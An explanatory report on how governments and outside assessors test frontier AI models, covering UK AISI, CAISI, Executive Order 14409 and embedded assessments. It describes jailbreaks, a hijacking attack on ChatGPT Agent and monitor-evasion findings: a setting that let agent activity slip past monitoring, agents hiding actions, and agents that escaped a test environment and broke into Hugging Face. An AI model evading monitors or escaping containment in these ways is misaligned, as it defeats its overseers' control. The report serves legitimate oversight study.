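# Trusted-tester arrangements between AI developers and governments: what is tested, who reports flaws, and how disputed findings are settled

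## Background: how and why AI models are tested before release

In a trusted-tester arrangement, an AI developer lets selected people outside the team that built a model test it before release, or gives them deeper access to a released model than any customer gets. The testers measure what the model could help a malicious person do and try to get past its protections. The best-known testers work for two government institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers give these institutes access voluntarily, which can cause problems when the two sides interpret a result differently, as Anthropic and the US government did in June 2026 over a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

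### The models and their protections

The testing concerns "frontier" models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems at most a year behind the best in existence. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind all build them. Because the models are general-purpose, the same ability can be used to help or to harm. For example, a model that can help a hospital's security staff find flaws in its software can also help a thief find them.

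Developers therefore add safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a chemical weapon. They also use classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read users' messages and the model's replies and block exchanges that look dangerous. They monitor accounts over time and ban those that repeatedly trigger the classifiers.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across a wide class of requests, while a narrow one works for only a few. Testers care most about universal jailbreaks because once one circulates, anyone can copy it to get answers to many dangerous questions. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that after months of repairs, UK AISI's experts could still build universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's biological safeguards,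 but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off a large number of warning flags. Account monitoring adds another layer of protection, and an ordinary user would probably have lost the account before finishing the attack.

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model. The card reports the tests they ran, the abilities they found and the safeguards they put in place. It may also include outsiders' tests, but the developer writes the card, so readers get an outside tester's findings in the developer's words unless the tester also publishes them.

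### Why developers agree, and why governments want to be early

A developer's staff know their own model better than any outside tester does, but they know much less about weapons programmes and hostile intelligence services. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who would attack, and how) as the expertise that governments bring. Some of that knowledge is secret, and the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argues that only governments can run evaluations on national security because the work requires very sensitive knowledge.

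Developers also want people to believe them. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the record of other industries. They add that publishing more would not fully solve the problem, since many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. OpenAI lists trust and accountability among its reasons for taking part. It also has a political interest in the national tester's success, because it wants a single national regime. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for federal testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI as part of that regime.

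The credibility a developer gains this way depends on how much of the test it controls, and Brundage and colleagues think it controls a good deal. Developers usually grant access to non-public information under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, made the case for outside testing in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), complaining that the only people testing new models for safety were the companies developing them. One reason to test before release is that the developer can still change the safeguards while nobody outside is exploiting the flaw. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, makes this point about Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released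 without letting UK AISI test it first, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. UK AISI could still find problems in a later review, but its findings could no longer shape the safeguards at launch.

The other reason for testing is to give governments advance warning of what a model can do. The founders of Britain's institute wanted it to act as an early warning system and to "minimise surprise". If officials know in advance that a model is unusually good at breaking into computers, they can start preparing defences before attackers have the model. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, applies similar reasoning to cyber attacks and invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access, according to a summary by lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine.

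Testing before release leaves testers little time. When the British and American institutes tested a Claude model together in 2024, they warned in their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) that real users would probably find further ways to improve the model's performance and bypass its safeguards because they would have longer to try. A year later, OpenAI drew the related lesson that ongoing work with a tester can go deeper than a one-off check before launch. The agreements between developers and the two institutes therefore also cover testing after release.

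### How the two institutes came about

Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team, had been working for four months when the country hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* records that the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023. The same day, governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, backed testing new models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The institute's founders decided that it would not be a regulator, take responsibility for release decisions or declare any system "safe". Within months, the institute reported that it had begun testing models before release.

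The U.S. AI Safety Institute was set up following President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. On 29 August 2024 it announced its first agreements, with two developers. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after release, and would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

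The first joint results concerned Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. The American and British institutes separately tested its abilities in biology, cyber attack and software development, as well as its safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports similar results from both institutes on the safeguards. Publicly available jailbreaks got past them in most cases in the version the Americans tested, and the British team could routinely get past them in its version. Both institutes noted that other AI systems had shown the same weakness. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the next joint test, of OpenAI's o1, which was released on 5 December 2024.

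In 2025 Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told Fortune (2025) that the government appeared to be signalling that it no longer saw bias and discrimination as a priority. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he attacked "censorship and regulations" and also asked CAISI to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. He kept the voluntary agreements with developers and told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyber attacks, biological threats and chemical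 weapons.

So the rhetoric changed more than the laboratory work did, at least where misuse was concerned. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments on model safety* described the renaming as symbolic and noted that some of the safety work was continuing. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that remained unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. The earlier partners had also renegotiated their terms to fit the administration's directives. (In autumn 2026 the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported.)

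### One test, from access to publication

UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards shows the usual order of events. It began in May 2025 and continued through the release of two products that summer. Most of the detail comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the work as a success.

OpenAI began by giving the British team unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. The team also received "helpful-only" variants of the models, from which OpenAI had removed certain guardrails. Testers need these variants to measure a model's abilities, because they can't tell what a model is able to do when it refuses to answer. Anthropic says the variants also help testers score how harmful a jailbroken answer is. OpenAI also switched off some of its protections,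 including the system that bans accounts.

Before testing starts, the developer and the tester may disagree about whether the tester gets access to the model, which version it gets, how long it keeps access, and which safeguards the developer removes. Mythos 5.1 is a clear example, since UK AISI had no right to insist on access.

Then comes the test itself. To test the safeguards, the British team searched for universal jailbreaks, partly by hand and partly with automated attacks. Tests of ability run differently, and the 2024 joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet explains the procedure:

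1. Staff try the model on a practice set of tasks and look for faults in the set-up that make it seem weaker than it is.
2. They correct the instructions and the software environment.
3. They run the full set of tasks.
4. They review the results and write them up.

Developers and testers can dispute whether such a set-up understates or overstates the risk from a model. A cheap or hurried test may understate what the model can do. In the 2024 tests, the institutes spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and said their results might be too low for that reason. Privileged access can also make a safeguard look weaker than it would be in practice. OpenAI pointed out that UK AISI had tools and information that real attackers lack, and that malicious users would find some of the failures much harder to reach. This is a fair point, though it also suits a developer that wants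 to play down a result, and a tester can reply that attackers have no deadline.

Next the tester shares its findings. A finding is a claim that a model has a dangerous ability, a flawed safeguard or a harmful tendency, along with the evidence for it. UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week, and OpenAI worked through more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Somebody has to judge the severity of each finding, meaning how much harm the flaw makes possible and how easily.

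That judgement can change quickly as testing continues. In July 2025 CAISI was examining ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI had received early access, but it attacked the system after release and found two conventional software flaws. At first it thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. (CyberScoop attributes this first judgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's own account attributes it to CAISI.) CAISI then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which plants instructions where an AI agent will read and obey them. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

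If the developer accepts a finding, it repairs the flaw. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day. Fixing the biological safeguards took longer. OpenAI changed the product's configuration, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some classifiers, and UK AISI then attacked the safeguards again. The parties can disagree about how thorough a repair must be. When government testers found a universal jailbreak against Anthropic's classifiers, Anthropic chose to restructure its safeguards against the whole class of attacks instead of patching only that one. A developer that only patches may believe in good faith that it has solved the problem, and the tester can check only while it still has access.

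The decision to release was OpenAI's, and it launched ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The British institute's founding paper disclaims responsibility for such decisions, and the 2024 joint report says its results should not be taken as a sign that a model is safe or fit for release. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet after receiving the findings on it, including that jailbreaks worked. The institutes cautioned that their safeguard results alone could not determine the model's risks, and that a developer may have other measures against misuse. A developer and a tester can therefore accept the same test results but disagree about whether to release the model.

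Publication is the last step, if it happens at all. The institutes published their joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after the model's release, and UK AISI withheld its biology results. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the institutes on 12 September 2025. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a short notice that refers readers to the companies' posts for the details, as does NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) for the American side. There is a sound reason for secrecy, since a full description of a working jailbreak would let others use it. But it means that the public has OpenAI's count of the vulnerability reports and its description of the repairs, with no list from UK AISI to compare them with.

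## Who counts as a trusted tester

Developers let government institutes, private research groups and partner companies test their AI models, and anyone can try to break a model once it is on sale. What happens after a tester finds a flaw depends a good deal on who chose the tester, who pays them and what they have promised to keep confidential.

### Four kinds of tester

A **government evaluator** is a public body, or staff seconded to one, that tests models under an agreement with the developer. UK AISI and CAISI are the main examples.

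A **trusted partner** is an organisation that gets access to a model before its general release. The term comes from Executive Order 14409. US officials have also used it more loosely to describe the source of the report on Claude Fable 5.

An **independent assessor** is a private or non-profit body that tests a developer's models or safety practices by agreement with the developer. For example, the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures, among other things, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Agents are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. Another assessor, Apollo Research, tests whether models deceive or work against the people who built them. OpenAI has supported outside tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4. It asks some assessors to apply their own methods to an open question, others to review OpenAI's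 test methods, and others to probe a model using their knowledge of a field.

An **outside researcher** has no privileged access to a model and tests the product that every customer gets. Outside researchers are not strictly trusted testers, but developers still want to hear from them. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that developers have run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

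| | Government evaluator | Trusted partner | Independent assessor | Outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects them | The government hires the staff; the developer agrees to admit them | The developer has to agree to early access | The developer, by contract | Nobody |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Usually the partner itself | Varies; METR takes no fee | Their employer or themselves; sometimes a bug bounty |
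| Depth of access | Often deep, including models without guardrails | The model before general release | Anything from remote testing to work in the developer's offices | The same as any customer |
| What they must keep secret | The developer's secrets and sensitive security results | Whatever the contract covers | Whatever the non-disclosure agreement covers | Usually nothing, unless a bounty's rules require it |
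| Whether they may publish | Yes, but often only in part | Depends on the contract | Usually, after the developer's review | Yes, at their own legal risk |

Independent assessors vary a lot. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for this work. But companies it assesses, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, have given it access and tokens (in effect, free use of their models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

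Developers can also restrict what an assessor publishes. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it received a version without guardrails and could read the model's raw reasoning. In return, METR had to let OpenAI's legal and communications staff review and approve what it published.

An organisation can also be a different kind of tester in different tests. METR lists its tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships, but it tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen as an outside researcher, with no company involvement. The four kinds of tester therefore describe a tester's relationship to a developer during a particular test.

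### Trusted by whom, and for what

"Trusted" can mean three things. A developer trusts a tester with access when it believes the tester won't leak the model or the company's secrets. A government trusts a tester's reports when it is willing to act on them. The public trusts a tester to be impartial when people believe it would have published the opposite conclusion if the evidence had supported it.

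A government can trust a tester whose report fails to persuade the developer. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it attributed the report of a flaw to a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, Anthropic called the flaw "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said the government had supplied only "verbal evidence" of it.

UK AISI had the opposite problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It had a good reputation but too little access. Its experts found a universal jailbreak after six hours of work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that external testing it had organised confirmed the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks, but UK AISI couldn't properly test that version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public was left with OpenAI's word. That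 is slightly too harsh because OpenAI cited outside testing, though the public heard about that testing from OpenAI too.

A developer's trust in a tester is weak evidence that the tester is impartial. OpenAI gives Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, what both companies call "deep access". OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information cited in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down because it thought it could do more good by staying separate. That counts in its favour, but a reader would still want to know about OpenAI's interest before relying on Goodfire's verdict on OpenAI.

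Public trust is the hardest kind to earn because the public can't see what the tester saw. Brundage and colleagues propose grading assessments on four levels, based on how much the assessor must take the company's word. At the lower levels, the assessor relies heavily on information the company supplies. At the highest, the assessor could rule out deception by the company about anything important. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and say that the top two are not yet feasible. If they are right, anyone who relies on an assessor's report today also relies to some extent on the developer.

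### Amazon and New York

Amazon is hard to classify because it had invested in Anthropic, sold Anthropic's models to its own cloud customers and built competing models. It was also a source of the Fable 5 report. CNAS writes that within days of Fable 5's release, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it.

If Amazon's researchers had privileged access before the release, Amazon was a trusted partner in the sense of the executive order. If they used the released product, they did what any outside researcher could do, though officials in Washington were more likely to listen to them. The timing in CNAS's account fits either possibility. We can infer from the government's phrase "trusted partner" that officials believed the source, but not what access the source had.

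Amazon's interests conflict too. It invests in Anthropic and resells its newest model, so it loses money if the government takes that model off the market. But it also has customers to protect from a dangerous product, and as a competitor it gains when a rival's model is withdrawn. We can't tell from these interests alone whether Amazon was more likely to exaggerate the flaw or play it down, but they are a good reason for someone who doesn't share them to reproduce the jailbreak before anyone relies on the finding.

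New York's testing programme, by contrast, has few obvious conflicts of interest but little access. Governor Kathy Hochul launched it in November 2026, saying that the stakes were "too high to simply take AI companies at their word". The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University runs the programme. More than 80 scientists will contribute, using computing power from Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private institutions. But the centre can study only what AI companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

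The scientists at New York's state-funded centre are in practice outside researchers with unusually good funding. Government evaluators such as CAISI and UK AISI test under agreements with developers, and according to Engadget, New York has no such access. The state's RAISE Act, a law on large AI developers, will help a little, but it does not give the centre access to unreleased models. Developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027, and from then on they must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

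Although the centre has less access than some other testers, it doesn't need a developer's permission to do its work, so a developer that dislikes a result can't punish it by withdrawing access. Testers with deeper access don't have that protection, and those who work inside the company they are assessing are the most vulnerable.

### The case for working inside the developer

Most independent assessors have worked remotely, sending requests to a model over a connection the developer provides, often for only a few days. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* gives examples. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5. METR did most of its reported work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. UK AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

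More time would help, but it wouldn't solve the main problem that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) raises. Developers now use their strongest models internally to write code, run experiments and monitor other models. The danger depends on what those models are permitted to do and whether anyone would notice if they misbehaved, and a remote tester sees little of either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environment of an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An outsider who could only question the model remotely would have had no direct way to check the monitoring that failed to stop the agents.

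An embedded assessor works inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access to staff, documents and internal systems. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to have the same access as an employee doing similar work. They point out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing.

Those who favor letting outside testers work inside a developer get their best evidence from a pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, when one METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the software misclassify the agents' activity, so that activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A remote tester would have had little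 chance of finding it, and Anthropic's own staff had missed it.

Charnock and colleagues also argue that working on site can be more secure than remotely, because assessors can use company computers and leave sensitive material in the building. A developer may then be willing to show them more. Assessors can also ask for further evidence when something looks odd, and those who already know the systems can start work sooner after an accident.

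In a pilot at OpenAI, the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August 2026. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape security restrictions and use the full permissions of the person running them. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary, and the assessors could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from that summary.

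On-site access doesn't guarantee a thorough inspection, though. METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face break-in, spending six days on site. They couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

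In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators under an ongoing arrangement. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Later that month, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle gives the developer time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

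### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The post said the work also supported OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The four agreements differ a lot in scope and access.

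Apollo's is the most fully described. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months, looking for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of its successors. (Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers intend.) Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions:

- whether training rewards subversion
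- whether tests can provoke it
- whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally
- whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models, including unreleased ones, and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). Apollo will also see relevant training data, test results and records of behaviour flagged by OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names.

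Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo may explain how the removal affects what readers can judge. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

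METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding it for good results, and the model may learn to earn the reward in ways nobody wanted. METR can set its own priorities within that run and use the run's checkpoints (saved versions of the model), monitoring records, and records of the model's attempts at tasks. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. The two have agreed in principle on a second, wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), all four assessors, including METR, may publish after OpenAI has removed confidential information.

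Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks on site to check the alignment tests that OpenAI runs in the later stages of training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab wants to find out how well those tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward by cheating). OpenAI is giving it access to selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and some researchers' time. Transluce plans to publish its assessment, but it can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi. Both sides intend to run a second assessment with broader access, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027.

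Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of models during training to find faults and improve alignment. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that helps build a model's protections is badly placed to judge them impartially. It fits the definition of an independent assessor only when it reports the results to someone other than OpenAI.

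### Whether closeness compromises the assessor

Critics of the November agreements said OpenAI had kept control of what the assessors would see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team and chooses which staff they can speak to. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. She wanted assessors to be able to interview employees because employees can point out what an assessor has missed.

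Some of the criticism came from people who had worked on such arrangements at OpenAI. The company had recently fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the firings was that the researchers had inappropriately shared information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not that accusation is fair, employees who saw colleagues fired over it may be more careful about what they tell an embedded assessor.

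An assessor's dependence on a developer is a problem even when both behave well. An assessor that needs the developer's models for its research has a reason to stay on good terms, and the developer can decide not to invite it back. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to disclose their financial ties, and want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable assessor. They also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and assessors.

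Some evidence suggests that assessors can resist this pressure. METR and Redwood reported serious flaws in OpenAI's monitoring after working at the company as guests. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that in February 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, although it had access. But these examples don't show how often assessors have softened a sentence or left a question unasked, since outsiders would never hear about it.

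Charnock and colleagues had already addressed much of this criticism in a paper published two months before OpenAI's announcement. Some of the restrictions are normal in other fields. States must consent to each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency sends, and may have their own representatives accompany the inspectors. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room and can read the bank's systems but not change them. So a developer's power to vet an assessor's staff doesn't by itself make an inspection a sham. The comparison is limited, though, because bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have legal powers, while OpenAI's assessors are there by invitation.

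The paper's other replies concern terms the two sides should agree on before work starts. The developer should provide any further information an assessor requests, or give a specific reason for refusing. The assessor should keep editorial control, and should tell readers whether anything the developer removed was material to the conclusions. Assessments should run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Serious or unresolved concerns should go to the developer's board or another oversight body, and to the government if that fails.

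Those terms would make it much harder for a developer to suppress a finding, provided that it can't end the arrangement. The paper is weaker on that point because it suggests reassuring developers worried about their reputation with exit clauses that could let them withdraw before the findings come out. A developer with such a clause could suppress the report that the public most needs. The paper also concedes that while assessments remain voluntary, a company that takes part faces legal and reputational risks that its competitors avoid by staying out.

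OpenAI's agreements meet only some of these conditions. Apollo's rules on redaction come close to the paper's recommendations. But the paper recommends continuous work, while Apollo has four months and Transluce six weeks, and neither has an ordinary employee's freedom to talk to colleagues. OpenAI replied to the critics that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That may all prove true, but thezvi identifies a larger omission, which is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had given that kind of check as the reason for having embedded evaluators.

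## What developers and governments have agreed

CAISI has testing agreements with five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 added a second American scheme, in which the National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic spying agency, has the deciding role. Britain's arrangements are looser. Developers can formally decline any of these tests, but events in the summer of 2026 made some observers doubt that an American company could safely refuse its own government.

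### What CAISI and UK AISI get

NIST announced CAISI's agreements without publishing their texts, but its May 2026 statement describes the main terms. CAISI may test models before and after public release, and developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none. NIST says staff from other parts of government may take part in the testing and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of national security experts that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use secret questions.

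Besides identifying dangers, CAISI's tests are meant, according to NIST, to encourage voluntary product improvements and help the government understand the state of international competition in AI. Developers that take part therefore also help the government track the industry.

NIST's count of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 is hard to interpret because the agency doesn't break it down by company, subject, or whether the test came before or after release. The total could include many quick checks of products already on sale.

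The statement also omits most of the terms that would matter in a disagreement. It sets no minimum notice before a release, no minimum length of access, and no rule about which version of the model CAISI must receive. It does not cover whether a developer can withdraw partway through or what happens when a developer rejects a finding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

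Britain's arrangements grew out of a promise that developers made at Bletchley Park, which covered government agencies in ten countries and the EU, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. The access it gives UK AISI varies a lot. OpenAI let the institute work closely on its biological safeguards in 2025, but UK AISI couldn't properly test the final GPT-5.5 and reportedly got no early access to Mythos 5.1. The last two cases suggest that the institute has no firm right to test finished models.

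### Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is the part of the order that concerns developers. Its testing scheme covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was strong in biology but poor at hacking would fall outside it, though CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to complete two tasks. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, took the lead. NIST had only a consulting role, and the text does not mention CAISI.

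The agencies' first job was to build a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well a model can hack. They also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials. The government may share its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the order puts an intelligence agency, the NSA, in charge of judging commercial products instead of a civilian body such as NIST, and that secret criteria avoid the public comment that federal standards usually go through. Developers outside the United States may also hesitate to give their models to a US intelligence agency. CAISI's earlier agreements already allowed classified testing with staff from other agencies, so WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government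 Access to Frontier AI Models* is only partly right to describe classified evaluation by security agencies as a new layer. The main change is that the NSA can decide which models the order covers.

The other job was to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things:

1. ask the government whether a model in development is covered
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners"
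3. choose, together with the government, the trusted partners that will get the model early.

The partners are supposed to use their early access to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of such partners. But the order doesn't define who counts as a partner, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out, and it gives no criteria for choosing them.

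In return for access, the developer gets protection for its secrets. The order requires "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk (someone inside the government leaking or stealing the model), along with limits on how officials may use and disclose what they receive. It leaves the details for later. Under Section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a separate contract or another law. The Congressional Research Service also raises the concern that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would give hackers an attractive target.

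Section 3 ends by specifying that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause limits only Section 3, however. Section 5 preserves all powers agencies already hold under other laws, and ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of them, export controls, against Anthropic.

### When the 30 days run

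The order puts the 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, which normally happens before its public release. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, instead describes them as coming before the public release.

Suppose a developer has a covered model that it wants to give to selected banks and hospitals on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November. If it offers the government the full period, the calendar looks like this:

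- **1 September:** the government gets access and starts testing.
- **1 October:** the banks and hospitals get the model and begin looking for flaws in their own systems.
- **1 November:** the public gets it.

The government therefore sees the model two months before the public does. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release, officials would first see it on 2 October, a day after the banks and hospitals.

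The order sets no length for the partner phase, so the gap could be much shorter or longer than in this example. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered one week would still comply with the order's text. The order also does not specify what happens if a developer skips the partners and releases directly to the public.

Earlier drafts had reportedly set the government's window at 90 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) calls the shorter final window a compromise between officials who worried about national security and officials who opposed regulation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the change a "game changer" because developers could run the government's review alongside their other preparations without any delay. He added that the lawyers had told him the order meant calendar days, according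 to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).

Sacks's claim about delay is true only if the developer has a model worth testing a month before its partners get it. Developers often finish late, and outside testers of earlier models sometimes had less than a week. Sacks also wrote that the framework would apply only to models that represent a "meaningful step-change" in cyber ability, not to small updates. But the order mentions only a threshold, which a small update could cross.

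### The framework of August 2026

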